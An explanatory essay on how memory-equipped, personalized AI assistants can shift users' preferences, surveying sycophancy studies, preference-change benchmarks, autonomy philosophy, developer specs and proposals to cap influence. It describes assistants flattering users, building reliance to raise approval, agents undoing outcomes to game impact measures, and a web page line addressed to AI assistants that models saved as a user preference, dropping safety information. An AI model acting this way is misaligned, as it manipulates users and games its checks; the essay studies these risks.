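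*Recalling Too Well* (2026) describes how a memory system extracts notes, retrieves the relevant ones and formats them for the model. Each step could strengthen Dana's view of her quarrel with her sister. Her complaint that her sister started it might become the note "sister started the fight", which omits that this was only Dana's opinion. When she asks about the family holiday, the system retrieves the note because it mentions her sister. The model then treats the note as background and gives advice that fits it. Dana becomes surer of her view and complains more strongly, and the system stores the new complaint as well.

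Most of the evidence concerns how an assistant's memory affects its replies. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, a study presented at the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students at US colleges use a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one. The students sent an average of 90 messages. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each account ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?". The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

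Each model answered without context, then with a student's actual conversations, and then with a short memory profile that a language model extracted from those conversations. The last two columns show the estimated change in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
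| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

For three of the models, a profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it summarized. The profile can't have contained more information about the student than the conversations did, but it came with an instruction to personalize the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions matter more than the information. In three models, sycophancy rose by 5 to 15 points even when the context was unrelated conversations that contained nothing about the student. How well a model understood a student's personality made no significant difference.

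A second test, on political topics, gave a different result. The students rated how closely the model's explanations of policies matched their own views. Giving the model their conversations made no significant difference overall, but the match was closer when it had correctly inferred their politics. An assistant may therefore need to know little about Dana to tell her she was right, but more to explain issues from her point of view.

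The study measured the models' replies, not their effect on the students, and it used a simple memory system that the researchers built, which may work differently from commercial ones. OpenAI says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a general increase. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, did not become significantly more sycophantic with either kind of context, so the effect is not inevitable.

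*PersistBench* (2026) compared five models' answers to 200 questions with and without stored memories. Removing the memories substantially reduced sycophancy in all five models, but about 30 percent of replies still failed the test. Some of these failures may be false alarms, because the model that judged the replies could see the memories in both conditions and may have penalized replies that matched the user's beliefs by chance.

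The reply's effect on the user is harder to study. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) simulated 300 conversations and found that paranoia in the user's messages increased paranoia in GPT-4o-mini's, and vice versa. A language model also played the user, so this shows that the loop can occur between two models, but trials with people are needed to test whether replies affect humans the same way. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) adds that each side's earlier messages also influence its own later ones. Dana might talk herself into a grudge by repeating her story, even to an assistant that never took her side, so we can't attribute all of the change to the assistant's replies.

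Developers could try to interrupt this loop by changing how the assistant uses memory. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether an assistant ignores, limits, updates or uses a stored memory as the situation requires. For example, the assistant should ignore a note about the quarrel when suggesting a recipe, treat it as Dana's opinion when advising on the holiday, and update it once the sisters have made up. Avi Staiman and Hong Zhou suggest in The Scholarly Kitchen, a publishing blog, that systems should keep preferences about tone and format separate from a user's beliefs and conclusions. This would stop Dana's opinion from being stored as fact, but it would not fully solve her problem, because her request for warmth was enough on its own to make the assistant agree with her.

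### When the assistant misses a change

An assistant can also entrench a preference by continuing to serve it after the person has begun to move on. Suppose an assistant has been helping Dana wait for an apology from her sister, and Dana mentions in passing that her sister has been in the hospital. Dana no longer cares much about the apology but doesn't say so. If the assistant keeps helping her wait for it, she gets no support for her new preference and may drift back to the old one.

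Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, first measured how often people's preferences changed after a planned event. Over 13 weeks, 160 people completed seven surveys. In each survey, they described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks and rated, on a seven-point scale, six preferences that it might affect. They rated the same preferences again in the next survey. The researchers counted a substantial change if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. This happened after 17.5 percent of the 470 events with complete ratings. Some ratings might have moved that far without the event, so the figure is not an estimate of how many changes the events caused.

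The researchers used these results to set how often preferences changed for 360 simulated users, each with six months of generated conversations. One user likes philosophical discussions in which the assistant answers with questions. She then becomes a chief executive and wants direct advice, but never says so. When she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, a model has to choose the reply that suits her best from five options, one of which suits her old preference instead.

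The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8 percent of the questions correctly. Ten models did worse than the 20 percent expected from guessing, which is possible because the researchers kept only questions that five models had answered incorrectly without the conversation history. If wrong answers were spread evenly, 25 percent of them would match the outdated preference, but the average was 29.2 percent, and all 25 models were above 25 percent. The models were also less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but only by 2.7 points on average. Most of the errors therefore reflect a general difficulty in working out what a user wants, with a modest bias toward outdated preferences.

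Newer models still have this problem. On 200 questions about changed preferences, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5 percent and Gemini 4 Argon scored 63.5 percent. Neither did better when given only the relevant conversations, so the length of the history was not the main obstacle. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 22 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 11.

Better search through past conversations doesn't solve this either. One standard search method found the conversation about the life event for only 18.5 percent of the questions, slightly less often than random selection would have. A search for Dana's views on apologies is unlikely to find a message about a hospital stay, because that message doesn't mention apologies. The search will more easily find messages from the weeks when she said she was waiting for an apology.

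Li and colleagues tested what models infer, but did not measure whether outdated replies entrench preferences. An assistant can also cause problems by inferring too much. Three people read the conversations about the life events behind 60 questions, and the majority chose the intended new preference for 86.7 percent of the questions, so even human readers sometimes expected a different change. A new chief executive may still enjoy philosophical discussion, and an assistant that switches to direct advice could get her used to something she had not wanted.

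The test does not let a model ask the user questions, although the gain from one added sentence suggests that asking would help. An assistant could ask Dana whether she still wants to wait for an apology instead of guessing, but the question might give her the idea of calling first.

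## Is a change legitimate if the person endorses it?

If the question led Dana to call her sister, she might be glad of it the next day, and most people would see little wrong with the assistant's influence. But by the third month she would say, just as sincerely, that she is glad to confide in the assistant instead of her brother. Philosophers of autonomy have long asked which kinds of approval should count. Their criteria differ in what a person must approve of and how much the person must know.

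### Current approval, reflection and history

The least demanding criterion is current approval, under which a change is legitimate if the person is content with the preference they now have. Companies can easily measure this, at least roughly, with thumbs-up ratings.

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt argued that people differ from other animals in having desires about their own desires. He compared two drug addicts who both want the drug. One hates the craving and struggles against it, while the other is pleased to be addicted and would try to restore the craving if it faded. For Frankfurt, the craving belongs to the willing addict in a way that it doesn't belong to the unwilling one. He later added that it makes no difference how someone came to identify with a desire.

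Gerald Dworkin described autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's preferences and to accept or change them in light of higher-order preferences. He also required "procedural independence", meaning that hypnosis, manipulation or similar influences must not have produced the reflection. If the person must also know the relevant facts, the criterion becomes reflective endorsement, that is, approval on informed reflection.

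John Christman focuses on how a preference developed. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he proposed that a preference is a person's own if they did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention. Their judgment must be minimally rational, free of self-deception and unaffected by anything that inhibits self-reflection. This seems too strict for a pianist whose parents forced her to practice, since she would have resisted at the time but now loves to play. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), Christman asks instead whether someone who reflected on how a trait arose would feel alienated from it. The pianist can meet this test because she can deplore her lessons without feeling alienated from her love of playing.

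Frankfurt, Dworkin and Christman were explaining when a preference is a person's own, which is slightly different from whether someone else had the right to cause it. If a friend lies to get you to try a dish, you may fully endorse the taste you develop for it and still object to the lie.

### When the change produces its own approval

If an influence makes people like its results, their current approval can't show that the change was legitimate. Sycophancy appears to work this way. Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* cites experiments at Stanford in which people found sycophantic replies more trustworthy and became more certain that they were in the right.

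Measuring approval later doesn't necessarily help. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) imagines recommender systems trained for users' long-term endorsement instead of their immediate attention. This would discourage clickbait, but a system rewarded for endorsement can also gain by changing what people endorse, as it can under the final reward that Carroll and colleagues analyze.

Informed reflection rules out cases where Dana's approval depends on a false belief about her sister. It helps less if the assistant has changed how she weighs the facts. Suppose that three months ago she valued her brother for asking harder questions, but now she finds those questions tiresome. She already knows he asks them, so reminding her won't make her value them as she did before.

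Dworkin's condition of procedural independence is meant to rule this out, but applying it requires a way to tell influences that improve reflection from those that undermine it. A music teacher also changes the standards by which a pupil judges music. One difference is that a good teacher leaves the pupil better able to examine the teacher's taste and reject it, whereas Dana has had little practice at disagreeing with her assistant.

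The philosopher Gary Watson raised a more basic objection to Frankfurt in 1975. A desire about a desire is still only a desire, so it is unclear why it should have more authority than the one it is about. If its authority depends on a third desire, that desire's authority depends on a fourth, and so on without end. This is also a practical problem when an assistant can influence desires at every level.

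Christman's criterion works better because it concerns past events, which the assistant can't alter. Dana's contentment doesn't change whether the replies of the past three months almost always took her side. But the assistant can still affect what she thinks of those replies. If she has come to believe that loyal friends never take the other side, she will approve of how her preference arose. Christman would exclude her approval if the process itself had distorted her judgment, but then someone must decide whether her new idea of loyalty is a distortion or an insight.

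The result also depends on how we describe the process to her. If she had paid attention to any one reply, she would hardly have resisted a few kind sentences after a bad phone call, but she might well resist the whole pattern if she saw it all together. A fair test therefore has to show her the whole pattern.

### Permissible change and manipulation

Franklin and colleagues propose that a preference change should satisfy both a person's meta-preference about what to want and their "preference-change preference" about how their preferences are formed. A gambler may wish to lose interest in betting but still object if someone achieves this with subliminal messages. The change would then satisfy his meta-preference but not his preference-change preference. Franklin and colleagues do not give exact boundaries between permissible change and manipulation, and they leave much of that work to a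 future "Preference Science".

One account draws on Colburn's view that people should be able to understand why they hold a preference. It classes manipulation and induced addiction as unacceptable, and learning and deliberate self-training as acceptable. It also draws on Sunstein's suggestion that an influence is manipulative if it doesn't engage people's capacity for reflective choice.

Awareness can't be the whole test, because people often pick up tastes in food and clothes from their friends without noticing. A more plausible test is whether the person would keep the preference after learning what caused it. Most people would keep hiking if they discovered that they like it because their friends do.

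It is also unclear which preferences about change should count, the ones a person actually has or the ones they have reason to have. Franklin and colleagues conclude that people have strong reason to prefer methods that are not manipulative, serve their interests and advance their goals. But some people may not mind if an assistant flatters them into a new taste. If their actual view counts, an assistant can shape that view too. If the view they have reason to hold counts instead, the standard no longer comes from their endorsement, and someone has to defend it on other grounds.

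### Agreeing in advance to be changed

An assistant can ask for a person's approval before changing their preferences, so that the change itself can't have produced the approval. Suppose Diana, the tired woman whose AI trainer could nudge her off the couch, asks the trainer to make her like exercise. Unless the trainer gave her the idea, its influence can't explain her consent. Her request is also ordinary, since people join book clubs and take wine courses partly to acquire a taste.

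Diana can't know in advance what it is like to have the preference she is asking for. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard argues that this is normal for anyone trying to acquire a value. Someone who enrolls in a music class wants to love music but doesn't yet see in it what a music lover sees, so they act on reasons they only partly grasp. Nobody could consent to an education if valid consent required full understanding.

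Diana can give more limited consent by saying what result she wants, which methods she accepts and what she is unwilling to give up. Franklin and colleagues propose a framework that suggests why methods matter. In it, people come to prefer activities that are easier for them, that their surroundings encourage and that they have done before. The trainer could teach Diana a gentler routine, find a class that meets near her office or send her dejected messages whenever she rested. Any of these might lead her to like exercise, but she would probably agree only to the first two.

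Side effects are harder to foresee. Imagine that six months later Diana runs every day, even with a sore knee, has stopped going to Sunday lunch with her friends, and is delighted. She agreed to like exercise, but nobody asked whether she wanted to like it more than those lunches. She would have said no at the start, when she didn't know how good running feels, and she says yes now, after the trainer has spent six months changing what she enjoys.

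New members of a uniform exercise program could at least learn how earlier members fared. The Oxford philosopher Benjamin Lang acknowledges in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (2025) that personalization makes this kind of forecast difficult, because each person's advisor may behave differently and influence them differently. Diana could still learn something from averages across users, but less about her own case.

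Consent should also be revocable. Lang notes that we let people rewrite their wills and divorce their spouses partly because we accept that people change. If Diana tells the trainer to stop, her earlier request not to let her quit is a weak reason to continue. It is harder to know what to do if she has changed and doesn't want to stop. The trainer could ask her to renew her consent on agreed dates and show her, in her own words, what she hoped for and what she wanted to keep. This would remind her that Sunday lunch once mattered to her, though she might decide that it no longer does.

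### An advisor that reasons with the user

Lang believes that personalized advisors can handle such changes if they reason with the user. His proposed advisor would keep two models of a person, one as they are now and one as they would like to be, and give advice that narrows the gap. Suppose a lapsed vegetarian asks whether to eat the meat a generous host has offered. The advisor points out that she hopes to return to vegetarianism, and she replies that this ideal isn't hers.

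She could be right because the advisor misunderstood her from the start, or because her values have since changed. Or she may still hold the ideal and be disowning it as an excuse to eat the meat. An advisor that always keeps to its original model of her ("dropping anchor") will miss real changes, while one that accepts whatever she says now ("chasing the horizon") will indulge every lapse. Lang calls the difficulty of choosing between them the Anchoring Problem. The first policy resembles the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues describe, and the second makes current approval the deciding test.

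Lang's solution is what he calls co-reasoning. The advisor asks the woman whether she ever held the ideal, why it no longer seems right and how she felt when she heard the advice. Feeling guilty suggests that she has lapsed, and feeling distant from the old ideal suggests that her values have really changed, though neither is conclusive. She has to defend her claim that her values have changed, but not the new values themselves. An abrupt, large and poorly explained change needs more support than a small one with an obvious reason. The advisor can't veto what she does, but it may decline to update its model of her until she explains the change adequately.

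By default, the advisor supports the values a person has endorsed after deliberation. Lang does not make this absolute, because a considered view can be the worse one. Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing he is doing wrong. An advisor loyal to Huck's considered judgment would have told him to turn Jim in.

Lang's test combines informed reflection with some attention to history, and it could have helped Dana. In the second month, an advisor with a long memory might have said that she used to prefer her brother and asked what had changed. But her preference changed gradually, and small changes need little justification under Lang's rule. For the test to work, the advisor would have to compare her current preference with her preference in the first week, not her preference in the previous conversation, and consider its own replies as a possible cause of the change.

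Lang calls part of this worry the "interference problem". People tend to trust machines too much, and an advisor that seems to know them well could persuade them of something false about their own values, which they might then live by. The danger is greatest for frequent users who are impressionable or isolated. Lang suggests that advisors should influence people cautiously, with plain text and minimally biased facts, unless the user chooses otherwise. He does not think the problem is new, because advertisers, politicians, friends and relatives already influence what people value.

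In *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), Matthieu Queloz, a philosopher at the University of Bern, argues that this underestimates the advisor's power because the user and the advisor are only formally equal in the conversation. In a dispute about what the user really values, the advisor can cite 132 earlier occasions on which the user felt differently. The advisor may still be wrong, but the user will find that kind of recall hard to resist. Queloz worries most about companies or governments using such advisors to manipulate people. He also warns that advisors may turn injustices into projects of self-improvement, for instance by helping an exploited worker become more resilient.

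In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, Lang (2025) replies that strong evidence ought to be hard to resist. If thirty friends and relatives told you that your latest opinion was out of character, or you found the same pattern in your diaries, you should take it seriously.

This is a good answer when the evidence is independent of the advisor. Dana's thirty friends would have seen her life for themselves, and would probably disagree about some of it. But her assistant's records come from conversations it took part in. If it could cite 132 evenings on which she blamed her sister, many of those complaints would have followed replies that encouraged them, so the number would partly measure the assistant's own influence.

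Lang answers the concern about manipulation by arguing that his proposed advisor would take in information only from its user, so outsiders could steer it only through the basic assumptions that developers build in. He accepts that ensuring companies comply is a separate and difficult problem. Dana's case suggests that excluding outsiders would not be enough, since everything the assistant stored about the quarrel came from her. The other influence was the assistant's training on users' approval, which happened before she opened the app.

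Queloz and Lang agree on more than this exchange suggests. Lang accepts one of Queloz's three political constraints, that preventing domination should come before helping people fulfill their aspirations. He also supports another, letting the public contest the norms that advisors follow, though he has some reservations about how far democratic control should go. He rejects the third, that advisors should recognize civic burdens which personalization can't remove, arguing that an advisor that pressed civic ideals on an unwilling user would no longer be personalized.

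### What developers' rules ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and both documents mix several criteria. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Two of them are human agency and faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), aimed to maximize users' autonomy and their ability to customize the assistant, and had rules against sycophancy and against weakening users' ties to other people. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice.

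Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, is the final authority on how the company wants Claude to behave and is central to Claude's training.

| Subject | Company | Rule | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement and reliance | OpenAI (2025) | Be warm, but do not encourage isolation or emotional reliance | The user's welfare |
| Engagement | Anthropic | Be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about the user is | The user's welfare, and a process free of compulsion |
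| Reliance | Anthropic | Consider whether the user would endorse the reliance on reflection | Informed reflection |
| Sycophancy | OpenAI (2025) | Help users instead of flattering them or always agreeing | Process |
| Sycophancy | Anthropic | Do not flatter users | Process |
| Autonomy | OpenAI (2026) | Strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act | The abilities that informed reflection needs |
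| Autonomy | Anthropic | Respect people's right to decide matters within their own purview | Current approval |

The rules on sycophancy don't depend on anyone's endorsement, since they apply even to a user who enjoys flattery and would ask for more. Anthropic's text is closest to Christman where it treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. That rule would detect deliberate manipulation more easily than a gradual side effect, because an assistant can only disclose an influence it has recognized.

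Anthropic's rule on reliance doesn't specify whether Dana's earlier or later view, on reflection, should count. In the first week, she would probably reject relying on an assistant instead of her brother, but by the third month she would probably endorse it. A model that sees only her latest messages and a few stored notes will tend to predict her later view.

OpenAI's rules give Dana's instructions more weight. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it wants models to follow a chain of command, including users' instructions, partly because it values human autonomy. This mostly means relying on the user's current approval, within limits that OpenAI sets. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the new version also drops most of the detailed rules on style so that models can follow users' tastes more closely. Dana's request for short, warm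 answers is about style, and the trouble began when the assistant honored it. But the new value of human agency is a reason to ask what her sister would say.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. The user's case would be a useful addition, because following her stated wish and supporting her agency call for different replies. The rules also describe only how the companies intend their models to behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not always act as its constitution describes.

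### Dana before, during and after the change

Suppose someone asked Dana at three points whether she approved of confiding in the assistant instead of her brother.

| Criterion | First week | Sixth week | Third month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current approval | No, she prefers her brother | It varies from evening to evening | Yes |
| Informed reflection | Probably not, though she has little idea yet what the assistant is like | Uncertain, but she knows both and remembers why she valued his questions | Probably yes, partly because she now finds his questions tiresome |
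| Approval of the process | Yes to finding a patient listener, no to months of agreement | She can still object to the pattern and change it | Depends on what happened, and on whether she now thinks friends should always agree |

Dana may have found a more patient listener, or she may have drifted away from her brother because he sometimes disagreed with her. She could be equally content either way, so only her approval of the process distinguishes the two cases. She could hear the full story of the first without embarrassment, but she might not like what she heard about the second.

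Her firmer preference for waiting is easier to assess because it rests largely on a belief, so informed reflection might be enough to weaken the grudge. If she still thinks of herself as someone who doesn't hold grudges, she can also object by her own standards.

The sixth week is probably the best time to ask her about her brother. By then she knows the assistant well enough to judge it, and she still has the standard by which she preferred him. Her approval at that point would be better evidence than approval at the start or the end, though the assistant would already have influenced it somewhat. It would also help her to discuss the question with someone other than the assistant. Her brother has an interest in the answer too, but he is more likely to ask her what she would miss.

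## Should there be limits on how far an assistant may move a person?

Every test of endorsement relies at some point on Dana's judgment, which the assistant may already have influenced. A different approach is to limit how far an assistant may shift her preferences, in any direction and whatever she thinks of the result. Nobody then has to decide which of her possible preferences is best.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed measuring how far a recommender moves users' tastes from two courses of development that the researchers considered fairly safe. In one, tastes stay as they were at the start, and in the other, they develop while a recommender shows items at random. The further a system takes users from these "safe shifts", the more closely its designers should examine it.

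In a simulation, a recommender that maximized long-run engagement scored 7.49 by users' current tastes but −0.08 by their initial ones. The researchers then also rewarded it for showing items that would suit users' initial and randomly developed tastes. The scores became 5.28 by current tastes and 6.21 by initial ones, so the safer system had about 30 percent less engagement. The researchers had designed the simulation so that changing users' tastes would increase engagement, and real users may behave differently. They also accept that their method will penalize some harmless systems, because no list of safe shifts can be complete.

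### The five constraints of Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran apply a similar idea to AI systems in general. Their model describes each step t of a person's relationship with a system using five variables:

- xₜ, the state of the world,
- θₜ, the person's preferences, in the four layers from short-term wants to values,
- bₜ, the person's beliefs about the world,
- aₜ, the system's action,
- mₜ, the way the system presents information, frames options and asks questions.

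The next world state, preferences and beliefs depend on all five variables. Designers set mₜ, for example by adding suggested follow-up questions, while the trained system chooses aₜ. The model also separates beliefs from preferences, whereas the model behind the conspiracy example combined them.

The system should improve the person's well-being, as far as it can estimate it, but only in ways that satisfy five constraints.

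| Constraint | What it requires | Dana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Conflict between the layers of preference, added up over time, stays below a limit | Comforting replies don't keep working against her wish not to hold grudges |
| Endorsement | At the end, the person is not too dissatisfied with the course things took | In the third month, she wouldn't rather have had a different assistant |
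| Bounded influence | Preferences stay close enough to a baseline | She isn't much keener on the assistant than she would otherwise have been |
| Sound beliefs | Factual errors that affect preferences do not grow, on average | Her picture of the quarrel becomes no less accurate |
| Empowerment | The less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it keeps options open | While it is unsure whom she prefers, it doesn't steer her away from her brother |

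The coherence constraint has a loophole because its measure counts disagreement between layers, regardless of which layer changes to resolve it. If Dana stopped caring about grudges, her comfort and her self-image would no longer conflict, and the measure would improve.

The endorsement constraint evaluates everything using θ at the final step, so the verdict comes from Dana after the assistant has already influenced her. Kanwal and Tran chose a single end point for simplicity and mention approval over a longer window as an alternative. Bounded influence partly makes up for this weakness, because if the assistant can't have moved Dana far, her final verdict should be close to the one she would have reached without it. The reliability of her endorsement therefore depends on how tight the limit on influence is.

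### A cap on influence, with numbers

Let π be the assistant's policy and π₀ a baseline policy for comparison. The distance between the person's expected preferences under the two policies at step t is

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀]),

where E is an average over the ways events could unfold and d is some measure of distance. Kanwal and Tran then set two caps:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ for every t.

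Suppose we could score from 0 to 10 how strongly Dana prefers the assistant to her brother, and that her score would stay at 2 under the baseline. A fast assistant raises her score to 8 in the first week and keeps it there. A gradual one raises it by one point a week until it reaches 8. The table shows her distance from the baseline.

| Assistant | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 | Total |
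|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| Gradual | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 21 |

The total measures how long Dana spends away from the baseline, so it doesn't reliably limit abrupt change. If B is 25, the total rules out the fast assistant and permits the gradual one, which seems reasonable because gradual change gives her time to notice it and object. But an assistant that did nothing for five weeks and then moved her six points in the last week would have a total of only 6, although the change would be just as abrupt as the fast assistant's.

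Kanwal and Tran intend the second cap to limit speed, but their formula measures Dana's distance from the baseline, not how far she has moved since the previous week. If δ is 2, the gradual assistant breaks the cap in week 3, even though it never moves her more than one point a week. If δ is 6, even the fast assistant stays within the cap. To limit speed, the formula would have to cap how much the distance grows each week.

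The total also depends on when we stop counting. If Dana stays at 8 for a seventh week, the gradual assistant's total rises to 27 and exceeds the cap. Any lasting change, even of one point, eventually exceeds a fixed cap. An AI teacher that taught a pupil to love music could exceed it just because the pupil continued to love music.

Averaging can also hide an assistant's influence. Suppose an assistant amplifies whatever mood Dana starts in, so that she is equally likely to end up four points above or below the baseline. Her expected preference equals the baseline, so the formula gives an influence of zero. Developers could fix this by comparing the full range of outcomes instead of the averages.

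### Choosing a baseline

Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave the baseline, the distance and the caps open. Earlier work had shown that the choice of baseline can matter a great deal. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues penalized simulated agents for changing their surroundings, and some baselines led to perverse behavior.

In one experiment, an agent that used the starting state as its baseline took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt to keep a hungry person from eating it, because eating it would have been irreversible. An assistant with that baseline might discourage Dana from forgiving her sister, even if she was moving toward it on her own.

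When inaction was the baseline, an agent rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, earned its reward, and then put the vase back to be smashed, as it would have been without the agent. Similarly, an assistant that had helped the sisters make up early could reduce its measured influence by reviving their quarrel.

Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. When the action influences a person, this resets the baseline at every step, so the new baseline includes the effects of earlier influence. A cap on each step would then allow any total amount of influence, given enough time.

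None of these baselines suits teaching or therapy, where people often want a large change. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a human tutor may be the right comparison in education, but an unusually good AI tutor would count as a deviation from an ordinary human one. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence. But anyone who chooses a therapist as the baseline for someone with an addiction has already decided that the person should recover, and the cap was supposed to avoid such judgments.

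A penalty is more flexible than a cap. Krakovna and colleagues reduce the agent's reward in proportion to the distance, so that an agent may break eggs to make an omelette but won't break a vase to save a few steps. A penalty could likewise allow a music teacher's influence on a student if the lessons do enough good. But someone must then measure that good and decide how much influence it justifies.

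A limit's effect also depends on how distance is measured. An average over a hundred preferences would barely move when Dana changed whom she confided in. A company that profits from her attention would have reason to favor such a measure and a high cap. Users could set their own limits, but many would probably keep the default.

### How small steps add up

An assistant might also change a person substantially through messages that each have little effect. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models this for reliance, the share ε of a person's choices that follow an adviser's recommendations. Oberman leaves changes in what people want to future work, but reliance shows how a small effect can accumulate. It develops as

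εₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)εₜ + η(1 − εₜ),

where η is how strongly a message builds reliance, perhaps through flattery, and λ is how quickly reliance fades.

In Oberman's example, reliance doesn't fade and η is 0.01, so one message can raise reliance by at most one percentage point. The adviser maximizes approval, which rises with reliance because people who defer to an adviser question its answers less. A message that builds reliance is slightly less useful, which immediately lowers approval by 0.1 points. Each round counts 5 percent less than the one before.

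In a session of 15 rounds, building reliance in the first round would add 0.097 points of later approval, too little to make it worthwhile for the adviser. In a session of 16 rounds, it would add 0.102 points, which is enough. If the relationship has no end, the adviser does best to build reliance for 64 rounds and then stop, by which point the person follows its advice in about 47 percent of choices.

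A safety check of individual messages would miss this. Kanwal and Tran's running total could detect a similar drift in preferences, as long as nobody restarts it. If a company allowed a shift of two points per quarter and reset the baseline each quarter, Dana could move eight points in a year.

Oberman examines two remedies, a permanent cap on reliance and regular resets. The cap limits how much control a person can lose to future advice, but the adviser may still gain by building reliance up to the cap. Frequent enough resets remove that incentive. Neither remedy reverses the results of advice the person has already followed. A cap also limits good advice, and resets sacrifice useful continuity. Oberman also assumes that a reset lowers the person's reliance, but deleting Dana's chat history wouldn't necessarily do that.

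### Limits on how an assistant exerts influence

Because a numerical cap is so hard to specify, regulating the methods of influence may be more practical. One criterion is reversibility. Krakovna and colleagues measure how much harder an agent has made it to reach each possible state, compared with the baseline, and average the losses. States that become easier to reach don't count against the agent. By this standard, a good music teacher does well, since a pupil who comes to love string quartets can still enjoy pop songs. An assistant does badly if it takes up Dana's evenings until her brother stops asking how she is. But reversibility does little to protect someone who no longer wants to go back.

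User control over memory is another common proposal. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, wants people to be able to view, correct and delete what a system has learned about them, override single items and reset the whole profile. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) adds that each entry should show its date, its source conversation and whether it is the system's own interpretation, and that people should be able to restrict where a memory applies. Dana could then see that she said "sister started the fight" on the night of the quarrel, and keep it out of her holiday planning.

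Such controls help only if the user can tell which entry is causing the problem. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, asked five models about 100 everyday decisions and varied only what was in their memory. When the line "Prefers short, simple answers" was added, which is close to Dana's request, the share of replies that left out critical information rose for every model, from 16 to 64 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4 to 14 percent for Claude Haiku 5.5. Between 78 and 96 percent of these replies gave no sign that anything was missing.

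The note also affected choices that depend on the user's values, such as which kind of life insurance to buy. In 38 percent of its replies, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite picked an option without explaining the trade-off, compared with almost none when its memory was neutral. Dana could read her memory page, find an accurate note about short answers and see no reason to change it.

Inspecting saved notes is more useful when the user never asked for them. In another of Cahyono's tests, the models summarized a web page containing a line addressed to AI assistants. Two models always saved that line as the user's own wish for very short answers without warnings. Their later replies left out critical information 93 and 84 percent of the time.

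Cahyono had the models list what the user needed to know before they saw the user's profile, and only then adapt the answer. In four of the five models, this restored more of the missing information than telling them not to leave things out. An assistant could do the same for Dana by working out what it thinks of the quarrel before it considers how she likes to be told.

*Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (Zhou, Chen and He, 2026) would let assistants adapt fairly freely to preferences about tone or length, but require stronger consent and controls for health, politics, religion and signs of vulnerability. *HUSH-Bench* (2026) gives some support for these stricter rules. Every model it tested brought up irrelevant sensitive history unasked more often than relevant neutral facts, although the two sets of memories also differed in other ways.

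These rules would do little for Dana, because her note is about tone. Gârbacea also considers tone and length clearly suitable for personalization, but says safety-critical information must be the same for everyone. Cahyono's results show that these principles can conflict, because a harmless-looking note about style can remove a safety warning.

A further rule could forbid assistants from using personal data to argue for an outcome. Gârbacea warns that a detailed profile can reveal which arguments and emotional appeals will work on someone. Under this rule, the assistant could use what it knows about Dana's loyalty to explain why the quarrel hurts, but not to press her to call her sister or keep chatting. The rule would need an exception for goals she had set herself, such as her resolution not to send angry messages. But it would not have prevented her drift away from her sister, because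 the assistant mostly agreed with her.

### The case against strict limits

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, opposes strict limits on personalization. ITIF's *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy* (2026) argues that autonomy requires more than freedom from influence. People can't examine millions of products or films, so a system that remembers their tastes and narrows the options gives them more practical control. It may also widen their tastes, as when Spotify's weekly playlists introduce listeners to artists they might never have found.

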